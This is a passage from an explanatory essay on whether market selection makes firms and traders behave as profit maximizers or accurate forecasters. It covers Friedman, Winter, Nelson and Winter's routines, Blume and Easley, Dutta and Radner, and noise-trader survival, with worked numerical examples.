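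A defender of Friedman can answer that Winter's conditions are too strict. Economists usually want to know roughly how an industry will respond to a tax or a wage increase, not whether every firm in it maximizes profit. Enke and Alchian had both defended aggregate predictions of this kind. Tokumaru also cites a 1996 talk in which Paul Krugman defended maximization and equilibrium as useful fictions for organizing thought and pointed out that evolutionary biologists use them too.

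Averaging removes some errors. If 100 firms of equal size each miss the most profitable price by about 20 percent, and their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average price will typically be off by about 2 percent. But if they all adopt the same mistaken accounting convention, the average price will be as wrong as the individual prices. Alchian thought managers mostly copied one another, which would make shared errors likely.

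A record of successful predictions does not show that firms maximize, either. Winter gives the example of an economist who invites a skeptic to walk down the street and look for hundred-dollar bills. They will find none, as the economist predicts, but an evolutionary economist would predict the same. Winter compares the assumption of maximization to the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, which Friedman had used to defend unrealistic assumptions. The formula works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, and physicists can explain the difference. Winter wanted a theory of the firm that would likewise explain when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption.

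Predicting only the direction of a change makes the first condition much easier to meet. In Alchian's wage example, the industry shifted toward machines because some of the firms with more workers closed. No firm had to be using the best mix of workers and machines, as long as their mixes differed.

The prediction still depends on the other four conditions in some form. Firms have to keep their mixes of workers and machines while others close, or at least not change them in the wrong direction. Losses have to force firms out, which will not happen if a government or a wealthy owner covers the losses. If new firms with the same mix replace those that closed, the industry's average mix returns to what it was. And if wages fall again before the weaker firms have run out of money, there may be no closures to shift the average.

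## What did Nelson and Winter put in place of maximization?

Winter identified conditions under which selection might fail to produce maximizers, but his critique left open what economists should assume about firms instead. He and Richard Nelson, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, presented their answer in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms keep to familiar ways of working while results are satisfactory, search for better ones when they aren't, and grow or shrink according to their profits.

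Nelson and Winter took their picture of the firm largely from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon had studied decision-making inside large businesses. As Winter recalls, the group found that managers set prices, output and inputs through standard procedures, local negotiation and broad company policies, rather than by comparing the alternatives case by case. But the group paid little attention to how an industry of such firms would behave. Winter's dissertation had the opposite weakness, because he had mostly chosen his firms' rules to keep the mathematics manageable. After reviewing Cyert and March's 1963 book, he came to think that each approach could supply what the other lacked.

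### Routines

Nelson and Winter replaced maximization with routines, which are regular patterns of firm behavior that persist and can be copied. For example, a supermarket may reorder milk whenever fewer than 40 crates remain, and a drug company may spend 15 percent of its sales on research every year. Routines act like genes because they carry behavior from one year to the next, and search acts like mutation because it produces new routines. Selection works through profit, since firms with profitable routines expand and a larger share of the industry's output then comes from those routines.

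Routines can persist even when better ones exist. Much of a firm's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. Nelson and Winter took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a manager who wants to redesign her work has no description of it to start from. A firm also keeps its skills mainly by using them. If a bakery stops making wedding cakes for five years and its staff changes, the recipes alone may not be enough to start again.

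Nelson and Winter also compared a routine to a truce. For example, a sales department that likes discounts and a finance department that dislikes them may have agreed on a limit of 10 percent. Neither is happy with it, but anyone who proposes a new limit reopens the argument. Winter thinks the comparison helps explain why routines last, but concedes that it does little to predict how they will change.

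### One year in the growth model

One of the book's main simulations is a model of economic growth, which Nelson, Winter and Schuette (1976) had first published in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model*. All the firms make the same product. Each firm is just an amount of capital and a technique, and a technique is a fixed quantity of capital and labor for each unit of output. A simulated year runs roughly as follows:

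1. Each firm uses all its capital with its current technique. This determines how much it produces and how many hours of labor it hires.
2. The firms' combined demand for labor, together with the supply of workers, determines the wage.
3. Each firm pays its workers. What remains of its revenue is its gross profit.
4. A firm with a satisfactory return on its capital keeps its technique. The others search, either among techniques similar to their own or among those their rivals use. A searching firm switches only if the technique it finds looks more profitable at the current wage.
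5. Firms pay dividends and spend the rest of their profit on new capital, while some of their old capital wears out.
6. New firms may enter if they have found a technique with a high enough return.

The next year begins with the new techniques and capital stocks. Several steps involve chance, and their probabilities depend only on the industry's current state, not on how it got there, so the model is a Markov process.

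Suppose a firm has $1 million of capital and a satisfactory return is 16 percent. Its technique uses $2 of capital and 0.04 hours of labor for each dollar of annual output, so it produces $500,000 a year with 20,000 hours of work. At a wage of $15 an hour, it makes a gross profit of $200,000, or 20 percent of its capital, and does not search for a new technique. If the wage rises to $18, the return falls to 14 percent and the firm starts searching. It finds a technique that uses $3 of capital and 0.03 hours of labor per dollar of output. This would earn 15.3 percent at the new wage, so the firm switches.

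The firm now uses $100 of capital for each hour of labor instead of $50. If dividends take 6 percent of capital and another 4 percent wears out, the firm grows by 5.3 percent a year instead of 4 percent. A textbook firm would also use less labor after a wage increase, but this firm did so by reacting to a disappointing year and accepting the first improvement it found. Since a 15.3 percent return is still unsatisfactory, it will search again next year.

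### The comparison with American growth

The standard explanation of growth came from Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, who in 1957 analyzed US data for 1909 to 1949. He assumed that the economy had a production function, a formula for the most output that any combination of capital and labor can produce, and that competition paid each input the value of its marginal contribution. Growth in output per hour of work then has two parts:

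growth of output per hour = technical change + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

Output per hour roughly doubled over the period. Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the increase to technical change and the rest to additional capital.

Nelson and colleagues roughly calibrated their model to the American data and ran it under several settings. They did not try to reproduce particular years, but output per hour, capital per hour and wages generally rose in the simulated economies at rates broadly similar to the historical ones. The researchers also fitted production functions like Solow's to the simulated totals. The fit was usually very close, even though the simulated economy had no such function and none of its firms maximized profit.

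The second result is more informative than the first. Nelson and colleagues had used the American figures to set up the model, so its resemblance to those figures shows only that firms of this kind could have produced such growth. But if a production function fits an economy of rule-followers well, its fit to real data is not evidence that real firms maximize, because both theories predict the same result, as with Winter's hundred-dollar bills.

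The evolutionary models that followed face the same difficulty. In *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, Windrum traces a rapidly growing body of simulations back to the 1982 book. One of them, which Winter and colleagues (2000) later extended, reproduced many known regularities of industries from simple assumptions about differences between firms and the continual entry of new ones. Such regularities favor this account over maximization only if maximizing firms would not also produce them.

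Nelson (2005), in *Where Are We Now on an Evolutionary Theory of Economic Growth*, judged that research in this style was yielding diminishing returns. He and Winter had followed Solow in treating growth as a single total, which hides the rise of some industries and the decline of others. They had also concentrated on technology and neglected business organization, laws and institutions.

### When the most profitable rule changes

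Nelson and Winter warned against using selection to support the textbook theory. One of their reasons was that the most profitable decision rule under some market conditions may not be the most profitable under others. The growth of firms can itself change those conditions, as with the fuel made from waste cooking oil.

In the example above, the technique that uses more labor earns 20 percent at a wage of $15 an hour, and the other earns 18.3 percent. At $18, they earn 14 and 15.3 percent. Suppose the wage starts at $15. Firms that use more labor grow faster and hire more workers, which may push up the wage and reduce their advantage. At about $16.67, both techniques earn 16.7 percent, and selection no longer favors either.

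Elsewhere, Nelson and Winter built a model in which selection does produce firms that behave as if they maximized profit. Prices stay constant and every firm has access to the same technology, so the same kind of firm is always the most profitable. These firms retain the most earnings, grow the fastest and eventually dominate the industry. Friedman's conclusion holds here because growth never changes how firms rank by profitability.

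A defender of Friedman could reply that a firm that recalculated its best technique at every wage would always rank first, which is true if the calculation is free. But suppose it requires analysts who cost 1 percent of capital a year. At a wage of $15, the calculating firm earns 19 percent and slowly shrinks relative to a firm that always uses the more labor-intensive technique. At $18, it earns 14.3 percent and slowly grows relative to that firm. Its long-run prospects therefore depend on how often and how much the wage changes, and in a stable industry selection may favor firms that do not calculate.

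### Are routines replicators?

Nelson and Winter compared routines with genes informally. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, tried to make the comparison precise, using the anthropologist Robert Aunger's definition of replication. Under this definition, the original must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original in the relevant respects, the information that makes them alike must come from the original, and the process must turn one entity into two.

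They first apply the definition to individual habits. They define a habit as an acquired disposition to behave in a certain way in certain situations, and it can go unused for long periods. Suppose an apprentice imitates the way a baker shapes loaves until she does it without thinking. Her habit meets all four conditions. Her brain need not be like the baker's, though, because she copied the baker's behavior. Genes replicate differently, since cells copy the DNA itself.

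Hodgson and Knudsen argue that routines are replicators too, and that firms are what the philosopher David Hull called interactors. An interactor carries replicators, and how it fares in its environment determines whether they persist, as an animal's survival determines whether its genes do. When a bakery closes, its routines disappear unless departing staff take them elsewhere.

This description suits a restaurant chain that opens new branches by sending out experienced cooks. It fits less well when a single factory doubles its output by buying more machines, because the routine covers more output without being copied. But selection needs only persistence or copying, so the factory's routine still gains influence if it stays the same while the factory grows. Tacit knowledge makes copying between firms harder, because rivals will struggle to copy a routine that the firm's own managers cannot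 describe.

### Deliberate change

Biologists call the idea that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives "Lamarckian". Nelson and Winter called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian" because firms in trouble look for new routines and keep the ones they adopt. Hodgson and Knudsen agree that acquired characteristics can spread this way. For example, an apprentice who copies a baker also copies any changes the baker has made to his technique since learning it. But they deny that this makes Lamarckism an alternative to Darwinism, since one still has to explain why some acquired practices last and others do not.

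How well the label fits depends on what corresponds to the gene. If routines correspond to genes, a firm that revises a routine changes the gene itself, which is more like a directed mutation than the inheritance of an acquired characteristic. How much the firm knows when it makes the change matters more for a selection argument than whether the label fits.

Nelson's *Theorizing About Economic Change* (1995) illustrates partial knowledge with an example from the historian Walter Vincenti about aircraft design. By the late 1920s and early 1930s, planes had become fast enough that designers knew they could improve on the usual way of attaching the wheels. They knew of several more streamlined arrangements but disagreed about which was best. Their knowledge had narrowed the options, but it took trials of the competing designs to show that retractable wheels worked best of those they tried.

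In his 2005 paper, Nelson conceded that he and Winter had played down this kind of knowledge because they wanted to show that good practice could arise without foresight. Strong knowledge lets people rule out dead ends, recognize early whether an approach is promising and judge the results accurately. It also lets engineers test a model or a pilot plant and discard a bad design without staking the firm's future on it.

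Conclusion (b), that survivors' behavior is close to the best available, could therefore be true of a firm's engineering mainly because its laboratory rejected the bad designs, and the elimination of other firms may have contributed very little. Laboratories help less with organizational practices, which Nelson calls "social technologies" and thinks evolve less reliably than physical technologies. A firm may have to use a new management structure for several years to find out whether it works, and even then other changes may obscure the result.

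It is also less clear what makes an organizational practice successful. Nelson's 1995 survey compares several explanations of how large modern corporations took their present form. The historian Alfred Chandler thought their structures solved the problem of running big, diverse businesses efficiently. Marxist writers emphasize that these structures made skilled workers less important and gave more power to capital. Neil Fligstein stresses how corporations responded to laws and public policy. All three explanations are compatible with the survival of the large corporation, so choosing between them would require comparing firms that differed in efficiency, in their dependence on skilled labor or in the laws they faced.

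### Predictions that maximization does not share

Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected in 2005 that research on routines treated organizations as if they had properties of their own and neglected the individuals in them. Winter replies that he and Nelson had offered an account of individuals, based on skill and habit instead of calculation. He cites a 1994 experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan in which pairs of people played a cooperative game. The pairs got faster with practice, but their speed depended on how the problem was presented, not just on its logical structure. A perfectly rational player would make the same choices in any two versions with the same logic.

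Winter calls this the most fundamental of the experimental challenges to the rational actor model. The experiment supports the claim that people store routines as skills, but it had no market in which faster pairs could displace slower ones, so it doesn't show whether competition would reward people who adapt better to a new presentation.

Under the search rule in the growth model, a firm that earns a satisfactory return does not look for improvements, but a fall in profit can make it start. Lester's Southern employers described this kind of response to higher wages. But a maximizing firm might respond the same way if it had considered the search too expensive before higher wages made saving labor more valuable.

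A rent increase would be a better test. It reduces profit by a fixed amount without making production improvements more valuable, so a maximizer with enough money to stay in business has no new reason to search. A firm in Nelson and Winter's model would start searching if the higher rent pushed its return below the satisfactory level. Researchers could compare similar firms whose leases happened to expire before and after a rise in local rents, but they would need to exclude firms whose customers or wages had changed at the same time.

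The theory also implies that productivity differences between firms in the same industry should last, because tacit routines are hard to copy and satisfied firms do not search.

Later work on "dynamic capabilities" is harder to test. David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen used this term in 1997 for a firm's ability to reorganize its skills and resources as conditions change. Winter's example is Intel, which for decades brought out a new generation of chips every 18 to 24 months. Although each generation was new to the world, Intel had developed a practiced way of making such changes. Winter acknowledges that the concept can be criticized as circular if researchers recognize the capability only when they see a firm adapt successfully. To avoid this, they would have to identify the supposedly helpful practices before conditions change, then see whether firms with those practices do better than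 firms without them.

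## Does competition among firms lead to the outcome that maximizing firms would produce?

Nelson and Winter held prices constant in the model where selection did produce maximizers. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Lawrence Blume and David Easley of Cornell University point out that Nelson and Winter never traced the effect of changing prices through a whole economy. Blume and Easley had done so in their 2002 paper, which took up Koopmans's objection.

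In that paper, Blume and Easley divided the market selection hypothesis into two claims. The first is that competition drives out firms that do not maximize profit. The second is that the market reaches the competitive equilibrium, with the prices and output that an economy of maximizing firms would produce. These are close to conclusions (b) and (c) above. Friedman argued mainly for the first claim, but economists who predict prices or judge whether an economy wastes resources also rely on the second.

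### Owners who cannot borrow

In the basic model, workers supply the inputs and spend their income on consumer goods. Each firm has one owner, who receives its revenue and divides it between personal consumption and inputs for the next period. Nobody can lend or borrow, so a firm can grow only by reinvesting its own profit (retained earnings). Doubling a firm's inputs doubles what it can produce, so no firm is too big to keep growing. Each firm follows a fixed decision rule, which may or may not maximize profit. Owners foresee future prices correctly, even if their firms use these forecasts badly.

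With no new firms entering and no outside shocks, this setup meets most of Winter's conditions, but profit leads to growth only to the extent that the owner reinvests it.

Blume and Easley's main theorem compares any two owners, h and k. Each has a discount factor β, a number below one that measures how much the owner values consumption next period relative to consumption now. R is the return on an extra dollar invested in the owner's firm. For each period, one calculates

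(β_k × R_k) / (β_h × R_h)

and multiplies the results together. If the product approaches zero as time passes, then k's share of all retained earnings approaches zero, and so does k's consumption.

Owners with logarithmic utility reinvest a fraction of their revenue exactly equal to their discount factor, β. Suppose two firms start at equal size and return $1.08 and $1.06 a year per dollar invested. If both owners have a discount factor of 0.95, the more profitable firm will be twice as large as the other after about 37 years. But if its owner has a discount factor of 0.93 and the other owner has one of 0.96, the less profitable firm will be twice as large after about 53 years. The family firm that paid out four-fifths of its profit fell behind for the same reason.

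The form of an owner's one-period utility does not affect who survives, provided that extra consumption becomes extremely valuable to the owner as consumption nears zero. Owners can differ in which goods they like or how much they mind an uneven income. With less patience or a lower return, the losing owner, k, prefers to consume more now and let the firm run down, so k's low saving is not a mistake.

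A maximizer is sure to drive out a non-maximizer under the following conditions:

- The two owners are equally patient.
- The maximizer never earns less than the other firm would on the same budget, and keeps doing better by at least some fixed proportion, such as 1 percent, in an endless series of periods.
- The non-maximizer does not earn increasing returns as it invests more.

A firm can survive with a rule that is wrong only at prices that no longer occur, like the firm in Winter's model that always makes 10 units. A badly run shipyard can shrink relative to a well-run bakery, even though they are in different industries, because only patience and returns matter. But if the shipyard is the only producer of something people cannot do without, the price will rise as the shipyard shrinks, until the shipyard earns enough to stay in business.

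### A market that never settles

To examine the claim about the market, Blume and Easley assume that everyone has the same discount factor and that each technology has at least one maximizing firm. The economy may never settle down, but if it does so with all the technologies in use, it reaches a competitive equilibrium. The outcome is then Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

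Their simplest example has two maximizing firms and one worker, who supplies one unit of input each period. From a unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 unit of good x and 0.1 units of good y. Firm 2 makes 0.001 units of x and 1 unit of y. Consumers' preferences depend on a number r. When r is close to 1, the goods are near substitutes, like two brands of rice. When r is strongly negative, people want them in almost fixed proportions, like cups and saucers. Prices then follow the rule

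price of x / price of y = (quantity of x / quantity of y)^(r − 1)

If r is −3, a 10 percent increase in the quantity of x relative to y lowers its relative price by about 32 percent.

Production takes one period, so what a firm can sell now depends on what it could afford to make in the previous period. If firm 1 has too much capital, it produces so much x that the price collapses and the firm makes a loss. It can then afford too little input, so x becomes scarce and the firm makes a large profit. These swings fade and the economy reaches its equilibrium when r is above −1.49, but they continue forever when r is below that value.

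At r = −3, firm 1 has about 53 percent of the capital in equilibrium, and x costs 0.90 times as much as y. If firm 1 starts with 50 percent instead, the first four periods look like this:

| Period | Firm 1's share of capital | Price of x relative to y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.0075 |

In the fifth period, firm 1's share falls to 0.36. The fluctuations are more regular when r is between −1.49 and about −2.22, where firm 1's share ends up alternating between two values. As r falls further, the cycle lengthens to four periods and then doubles repeatedly, and when r is negative enough, the share moves chaotically.

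Both owners foresee the losses, but each can carry income into the next period only by buying inputs for their own firm. No reallocation of inputs would produce more of both goods, but the economy never produces the mix that consumers want.

### How efficient firms can vanish

With four firms, the economy can also waste inputs. In Blume and Easley's second example, firms 1 and 2 specialize, while firms 3 and 4 make more even mixtures of the two goods, x and y. The specialists are more efficient together. If firm 1 gets about 26 percent of the input and firm 2 gets the rest, they make as much x as firm 4 would make from all of it, and 9 percent more y.

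However, price swings hurt specialists more. Suppose a unit of input costs $1 and each firm reinvests all its revenue. The table compares two years of steady prices ($0.95 for x and $1 for y) with two years of swinging prices (first $2 for x and $0.25 for y, then the reverse). The prices are illustrative, but the outputs come from the example.

| Firm | Output of x and y per unit of input | $100 becomes, at steady prices | $100 becomes, at swinging prices |
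|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0.1 | $110 | $91 |
| 2 | 0.05 and 1 | $110 | $70 |
| 3 | 0.9 and 0.15 | $101 | $96 |
| 4 | 0.3 and 0.7 | $97 | $114 |

Firm 4 goes from last place to first. Firm 1 doubles its money in the good year but loses more than half of it in the bad one.

Blume and Easley find that the economy converges to its efficient equilibrium when r is above −1.71. Just below that, prices begin to cycle, but still only the specialists survive. As r falls further, firm 4 begins to survive at about −1.78, firm 2 disappears at about −5.24, and firm 3 begins to survive at about −6.28. Below about −7.64, only the two inefficient firms survive.

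Firms 3 and 4 need not maximize profit in this example. If they follow worse rules that happen to give these outputs, non-maximizers drive out maximizers. The theorem still holds, because neither specialist consistently earns more than the firms that displace it. A merger of firms 1 and 2 would reverse the result, since a single owner could divide the capital between the two technologies and beat firms 3 and 4.

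New technology may also fail to spread. Blume and Easley start with only firms 3 and 4, make r very negative, and let a newcomer discover firm 1's technology. Any competitive equilibrium would use that technology, but in their simulations the newcomer loses everything, even when it starts with a third of the economy's capital.

### Why capital markets do not repair the argument

If people could invest in one another's firms, someone who foresaw a glut of x would move money from firm 1 to firm 2, and the swings would shrink. Blume and Easley add a market for these investments and a market for loans. They prove that if everyone forecasts correctly, the economy reaches a competitive equilibrium.

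But selection does not eliminate any firms in this economy. Investors know which firms are badly run and never fund them, so those firms never operate. Friedman had used selection to avoid assuming that businessmen are well informed, but this result requires investors who are equally well informed.

When investors' expectations differ, some may put money into bad firms. The survival of these firms then depends on whether the market eliminates investors with wrong beliefs. Blume and Easley return to the example with two firms, keep r at −3, and add a technology that produces only 80 percent as much as firm 2's. One investor always expects the equilibrium prices and avoids the poor technology. The other always puts 87.5 percent of his money into firm 1 and the rest into the poor technology.

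The investor with the equilibrium forecast takes over the market only if he starts with more than about 99.94 percent of the wealth. Otherwise, his share eventually fluctuates between 38 and 71 percent, and the poor technology stays in use. His forecast is correct only when he owns all the wealth. At other times, firm 1, where the other investor has most of his money, may earn more than he expects.

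This example depends on an arbitrary choice. The investor with the equilibrium forecast expects firms 1 and 2 to earn the same return, so he is indifferent to how he divides his money between them. Blume and Easley chose a particular cubic formula for this division, and they acknowledge that other cubic formulas would let him take over from any starting point. The example therefore shows that investors with wrong forecasts can keep poor firms alive, but not that they usually will.

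In Blume and Easley's examples where investors are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, an investor who always forecasts correctly, even while others make mistakes, gradually displaces anyone who backs badly run firms. But she has to anticipate everyone else's errors. In one example, a mistaken investor moves all his money to a different firm every thirteenth period, and she has to move hers at the same time to offset this. Blume and Easley object that assuming such an investor exists does not explain how anyone became so well adapted to the economy.

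### Paying dividends or staying alive

The economies above have no random shocks. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) study a firm whose earnings vary randomly around a positive average. The earnings add to the firm's cash, the manager decides how much to pay out to investors, and the firm goes bankrupt if the cash runs out. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, with later payouts discounted, because investors gain nothing from money that never leaves the firm.

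The most profitable policy is to pay the owners nothing until the firm's cash reaches a certain level, and then to pay out everything above that level. An extra dollar of cash is valuable insurance for a firm close to bankruptcy, but less so as cash accumulates. At the critical level, a dollar kept in the firm is worth no more to the owners than a dollar paid out to them. Since the firm never holds more than this amount, a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it. Dutta and Radner prove that a profit-maximizing firm is certain to fail and that its expected lifetime is finite.

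A firm that keeps accumulating cash may survive forever. If it pays out a constant amount w each year, and w is less than its average annual earnings m, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

where y is its initial cash and s is the variance of its annual earnings. Suppose a firm earns $100,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000, and starts with $500,000. If it pays out $60,000 a year, it has a 63 percent chance of surviving forever. If it pays out nothing, the chance is 92 percent.

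A firm that is certain to fail can still last a long time. With an interest rate of 5 percent, Dutta and Radner's formulas imply that the same firm would maximize profit by paying out all cash above about $838,000, and that it would then last about 116 years on average. For the first few decades, it is more likely to stay open than the firm that pays out $60,000 a year, because it pays out nothing while its cash is low.

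Some firms are more productive than others, so investors may finance firms that do not maximize profit. Suppose investors require payouts with a present value of $1.20 for every dollar they put in. A firm that could deliver $1.50 can hold more cash than is most profitable and still meet that requirement. Dutta and Radner conclude that competition for funds would force every firm to maximize profit only if others could copy the most productive firm immediately and without limit.

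They also consider a market that new firms enter in every period. If some entrants in each period can last forever, their numbers keep growing while the number of maximizers levels off, so the maximizers' share of all firms approaches zero. But if 90 maximizers like the one above and 6 firms that will never fail enter every year, the maximizers level off at about 10,400, and the firms that never fail need more than 1,700 years to match that number.

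These results also depend on how one defines profit. Nelson and Winter meant earnings, and Dutta and Radner accept that a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model would select firms that maximize earnings. Takeovers might also limit hoarding, since a buyer could acquire a firm with excess cash and pay the cash out. Dutta and Radner think this would depend on how costly takeovers are.

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) asked subjects to withdraw earnings from a randomly changing cash reserve. Subjects moved decisively toward the most profitable policy when it also gave a high chance of survival, but they persistently kept too much cash to maximize profit when profit and survival conflicted sharply. Selection for survival could therefore favor behavior that people already show, although laboratory subjects do not face investors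 who want their money back.

### How special are the counterexamples?

The endless cycles require unusual conditions. In the example with r = −3, the relative price of x falls by a factor of about a thousand between the third and fourth periods. Anyone who could store x would profit greatly and reduce the swings, but the model has no storage. Firms also have no long-lived machinery and spend their whole investment on new inputs each period. As a crude check, if firm 1's share of capital moved only halfway to its new value each period, the economy with r = −3 would settle down.

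The result in which only inefficient firms survive requires even stronger complements. At r = −7.64, a 10 percent increase in the relative quantity of x lowers its relative price by about 56 percent. Learning might not help in such an economy, because firms 1 and 2 can both maximize perfectly and still lose. Blume and Easley argue that the problem is coordinating investment between firms, which better decisions within each firm do not fix.

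Results from related models are mixed. Beker (2004), in *Are inefficient entrepreneurs driven out of the market?*, shows that entrepreneurs with inefficient technologies can drive out those with efficient ones when people have limited opportunities to trade across time and uncertain events. But Beker (2008), in *Retained earnings dynamic, internal promotions and Walrasian equilibrium*, finds that an industry can approach the textbook outcome without outside finance. Firms in this model grow from retained earnings and may pay different wages because they offer different prospects of promotion. Profits still fall to zero in the long run if the output market is competitive and firms maximize the discounted sum of their assets. The lack of a capital market is therefore not enough by itself to refute the claim that competition leads to the outcome maximizing firms would produce.

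The claim that competition among firms leads to the outcome maximizing firms would produce is better supported, at least when the firms share a technology and their owners are equally patient. It also requires that no firm can influence prices, because a firm with market power may outlast maximizers by hurting them more than it hurts itself, as Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*

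The assumption that owners are equally patient is much more doubtful than the assumption that prices don't swing wildly, since an owner close to retirement may want to spend profits that a younger rival would reinvest. Before treating a firm's growth as evidence of good decisions, an economist would need to separate the return the firm earns from the share of that return it reinvests.

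## Do markets eliminate traders with wrong beliefs?

Friedman also made a selection argument about traders. In a 1953 essay on exchange rates, he responded to the worry that speculators make currencies unstable. He argued that speculators push a price away from its normal level only if they tend to buy when it is high and sell when it is low, which loses them money. In the mid-1960s, Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied similar reasoning to asset markets. If traders with better forecasts take money from traders with worse ones, prices should come to reflect the better forecasts. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, remark that people often wrongly attribute this broader argument to Friedman.

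### Mistakes that pay

Economists call people who trade on mistaken beliefs noise traders. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) studied noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary and do not affect prices. Those who underestimate risk have higher expected returns, because they hold more of the risky assets that pay more on average.

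Suppose a stock index returns 6 percentage points a year more than a bank deposit, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. A cautious investor who knows this puts half her savings into the index. An equally cautious noise trader thinks the variance is half its true value, so he invests all his savings. Reinvested wealth grows at roughly the average return minus half the variance, so she outpaces the deposit by 2.5 percentage points a year and he outpaces it by 4. The mistake helps only up to a point. If he underestimated the variance by a factor of six, he would borrow to invest three times his savings and would do no better than the deposit.

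De Long and colleagues found that noise traders can, with probability close to one, end up with a high share of total wealth, even though they take too much risk and consume more than rational investors. The rational investor in the example has still chosen well by her own standards, since she prefers steadier returns to faster growth in her wealth.

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989), an earlier paper by the same economists, lets noise traders influence prices. In its model, nobody can predict how noise traders' beliefs will change, so betting against them is risky even for someone who knows what an asset is worth. Rational investors therefore limit their bets, and prices can stay far from fundamental values.

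In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, traders' demands set prices. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, explain that when everyone saves at the same rate, this market favors traders with accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, because their portfolios grow fastest. A trader with accurate beliefs may still vanish if he has a different attitude to risk, and one with inaccurate beliefs may survive if his errors happen to bring his portfolio closer to the fastest-growing one.

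In Alvaro Sandroni's 2000 model, traders choose how much to save, so a cautious investor can make up for lower returns by saving more. Sandroni found that if traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible future event, only traders whose beliefs are or become correct survive. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley extended the result to every Pareto optimal allocation and to traders who differ in patience.

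### Deriving the survival index

An allocation in this model specifies what each trader consumes at every date, after every possible history of events. To find a Pareto optimal one, imagine a planner who gives each trader a fixed weight w and maximizes the weighted sum of their expected utilities. Each trader calculates expected utility with her own beliefs. Let β be a trader's discount factor, P the probability she assigned at the start to the history that has occurred, and u′(c) her marginal utility, the value to her of a little more consumption. After t periods, traders A and B must satisfy

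w_A × β_A^t × P_A × u′(c_A) = w_B × β_B^t × P_B × u′(c_B)

If the left side were larger, the planner could raise the weighted total by moving some consumption from B to A. Complete competitive markets lead to the same condition without a planner, because their outcomes are Pareto optimal. Traders buy claims on events they think likely and sell claims on events they think unlikely.

Because the weights never change, B's marginal utility must rise relative to A's if β_B^t × P_B shrinks relative to β_A^t × P_A. If total consumption is bounded and marginal utility becomes extremely large only near zero consumption, B's consumption must approach zero.

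How fast P shrinks depends on the accuracy of the trader's beliefs. Suppose the events in each period are independent, event s has true probability q_s, and the trader believes its probability is p_s. The relative entropy of the truth from her beliefs is

I = sum over all events of q_s × log(q_s / p_s)

This is the average amount per period by which the log of the probability she gives to what happens falls short of the log of its true probability. It is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. In the long run, her fate depends on her survival index:

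survival index = log β − I

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, apart from the condition on marginal utility near zero.

### A biased coin

Suppose people bet on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. A believes 0.6 and B believes 0.5. They are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, so their relative consumption is proportional to the probabilities they gave to the history. Each head multiplies A's consumption relative to B's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. In ten tosses with six heads, A gains 22 percent on B. The average gain in log terms is

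0.6 × log(1.2) + 0.4 × log(0.8) ≈ 0.020 per toss

which is the relative entropy of the truth from B's beliefs.

Now suppose B's discount factor is 0.98 and A's is 0.95. B's greater patience adds log(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031 per toss, to the growth rate of his consumption relative to A's, which outweighs his forecasting loss of 0.020. His relative consumption doubles about every 63 tosses, and A's share of consumption shrinks toward zero. As it does, the price of a claim that pays $1 on heads, relative to the price of one that pays $1 on tails, approaches 1, the ratio implied by B's belief that the coin is fair, even though the coin is biased.

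The table shows how the size of a mistake affects the outcome. The third column assumes equal patience, and the last gives the discount factor that would exactly offset the mistake if A's is 0.95.

| Believed chance of heads | Relative entropy per toss | Tosses to fall to half of A's consumption | Discount factor needed to match A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.0002 | 3,300 | 0.9502 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 136 | 0.9549 |
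| 0.50 | 0.020 | 34 | 0.9693 |
| 0.40 | 0.081 | 9 | Impossible (above 1) |

Patience cannot make up for a large mistake in beliefs, but a very small difference in patience matters more than a small mistake. Selection against small mistakes is also slow. With one bet a year, the trader who believes 0.59 would take about 3,300 years to fall to half of A's level. Even B, whose mistake is larger, would have about an 18 percent chance of being ahead of an equally patient A after 100 tosses if they started equal.

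If no trader has correct beliefs and all traders are equally patient, prices approach those implied by the beliefs closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. Selection can therefore make the market as accurate as its best forecaster, but no more so.

Several traders can also tie for the highest index. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley show that this leaves prices permanently unstable. If B's discount factor exactly offset his mistake, he and A would each have long stretches of consuming nearly everything, while the price kept moving between their beliefs. When each period has four or more possible events, a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish. This happens if her beliefs lie between those of the survivors, in a sense Blume and Easley define using log odds, because whatever run of events occurs, someone else has bet on it more heavily. She may vanish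 even if her beliefs are exactly right, if the others are patient enough to offset their errors.

### Traders who learn

The traders above never change their minds. In Blume and Easley's model, traders may also be Bayesians, who start with a set of possible models and shift their confidence toward those that predict well. Other things equal, the market favors Bayesians who include the true model in their set and, among these, those with fewer parameters to estimate.

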